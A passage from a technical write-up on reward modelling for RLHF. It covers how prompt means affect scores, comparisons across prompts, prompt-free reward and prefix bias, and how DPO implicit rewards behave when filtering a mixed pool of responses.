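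Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments show signs of both terms. They retrained the models on HelpSteer2 pairs and then subtracted the prompt means on HelpSteer. The version trained without mean ratings lost 0.159 points, about as much as the 0.141 lost by the version trained with correct means. Its loss function could not have taught it the level of each prompt, so any useful prompt-level information came from generalisation. The version trained on the means of other pairs lost only 0.067, which is consistent with wrong targets having damaged that information. A sign of the arbitrary term is that all 17 published scorers in one test gave lower average scores to responses on the longer half of the HelpSteer2 prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings hardly differed.

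The part of a prompt's average score that tracks human ratings seems to come from how well the responses fit the prompt, like f in the small model, and not from the prompt or the responses alone. Across HelpSteer prompts, the six core models' average scores had correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human ratings. Replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction cut these to between −0.03 and 0.15. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired each HelpSteer2 prompt with the same generic reply, the reply's score had no consistent relation to the prompt's average score. The core models' scores did reflect fit, since a response scored higher under its own prompt than under any of four random ones in 88% to 99% of cases, although the pairwise loss never compares one response under two prompts.

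Some of this ability may come from pretraining. The internal state of a base language model that had read only the prompt explained 11% to 40% of the variance in average scores for the three reward models trained on pairs. Some of the information was therefore available before reward training, but the reward models may not have used it. A more direct test would be to train reward models on the same pairs, starting from several different base models.

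### Asking annotators to compare across prompts

Developers could also collect the missing information by comparing responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) questions the habit of comparing only responses to the same prompt. In a typical dataset of N responses, each response appears in one comparison, which gives N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for every response would take on the order of N log N comparisons, so a reward model has to predict scores from features of the text. Sun and colleagues point out that this regression does not require both responses in a comparison to share a prompt, and they see no inherent advantage in requiring it. They tested cross-prompt comparisons as part of a set of more than 12,000 training runs, which covered six language models, two datasets and several levels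 of label noise.

In the small model, a comparison between prompts contains the term w₂ · ( g(x₁) − g(x₂) ), so it can correct a wrong w₂. An explicit reward model can learn from these comparisons directly because its score stands for the whole reward, whereas DPO would also need the difference between the two normalisation terms. However, Bansal and colleagues found that people agree less often about comparisons across instructions.

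### Prompt-free rewards and prefixes

A score may also contain a part that depends only on the response. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this part the prompt-free reward and the rest the prompt-related reward. They took preference pairs from the training data of an 8-billion-parameter reward model and replaced the prompts with random ones. The score differences stayed centred on their original values.

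This is compatible with the finding that reward models score a response higher under its own prompt than under a random one. If two responses score 5 and 3 under their own prompt and −4 and −6 under a random one, both scores fall by 9 and the difference is still 2. A test based on score differences cannot detect this shared fall, but it does detect that the model would rank the responses the same way under a prompt for which the other response was better.

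Separating the two parts takes more than averaging a response's score over prompts. Suppose y₁ scores 10 points higher than y₂ under one prompt and 1 point lower under four others. On average y₁ scores 1.2 points higher, although y₂ scores higher under most prompts. Averaging the preference probabilities instead gives y₁ a 41.5% chance of winning, which correctly favours y₂. Mao and colleagues therefore base their decomposition on preferences, and use the prompt-free part to decide which pairs to prioritise in training. They report that the resulting reward models generalise better.

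A reward that does not depend on the prompt can change the policy, as a bonus for length does. For example, in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Reddit answers, then added short sentences such as "I am a woman." to the start of the responses. On legal advice, a model based on Llama 2 preferred an answer with that sentence to the identical answer without it in 98.8% of cases. Adding the sentence only to the worse answer in each pair lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 79%.

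The bias appears to come mainly from the preference data. Before reward training, the base models differed in which prefixes they favoured. After training on Reddit data, they all favoured "I am a woman." over "I am a man." and over no prefix. Models trained on Anthropic's dialogues, whose responses are machine-written, preferred no prefix. For this feature at least, reward training largely overrode the preferences the models had acquired in pretraining.

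Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect by adding copies of each training pair with random prefixes and the original label. Ordinary pairs do not compare an answer with and without a prefix, so the difference in reward between the two versions depends on how the model generalises. The added pairs push that difference towards zero, on the assumption that the prefix would not change anyone's preference. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed about the same.

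### Implicit rewards in a pool

All of these experiments use explicit reward models or language-model judges, and none measures how well DPO's implicit rewards compare responses across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO in one test, but only to train on filtered data. They filtered a preference dataset with and without subtracting prompt means, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each result. The two filters chose substantially different data, yet both trained models won 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model. The judges often changed their choice when the order of the responses changed, so the test could have missed a real difference, and it remains open whether better filtering leads to a better trained model.

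The subtraction experiments suggest that implicit rewards should filter a mixed pool less well than an explicit reward model that learned equally good reward differences from the same pairs. Implicit rewards lack the normalisation term, which is close to the average reward of the reference model's responses when β is large. They therefore resemble scores with a prompt mean already subtracted. In the two-prompt example, the normalisation terms are 1.792 and 0.405, and the average rewards are 1.648 and 0.347. When β is small, the term is closer to the reward of the best available response, so the resemblance is weaker. Likelihood displacement could add further shifts that differ between prompts. Scoring the HelpSteer pool with a DPO model and an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs would test the prediction.
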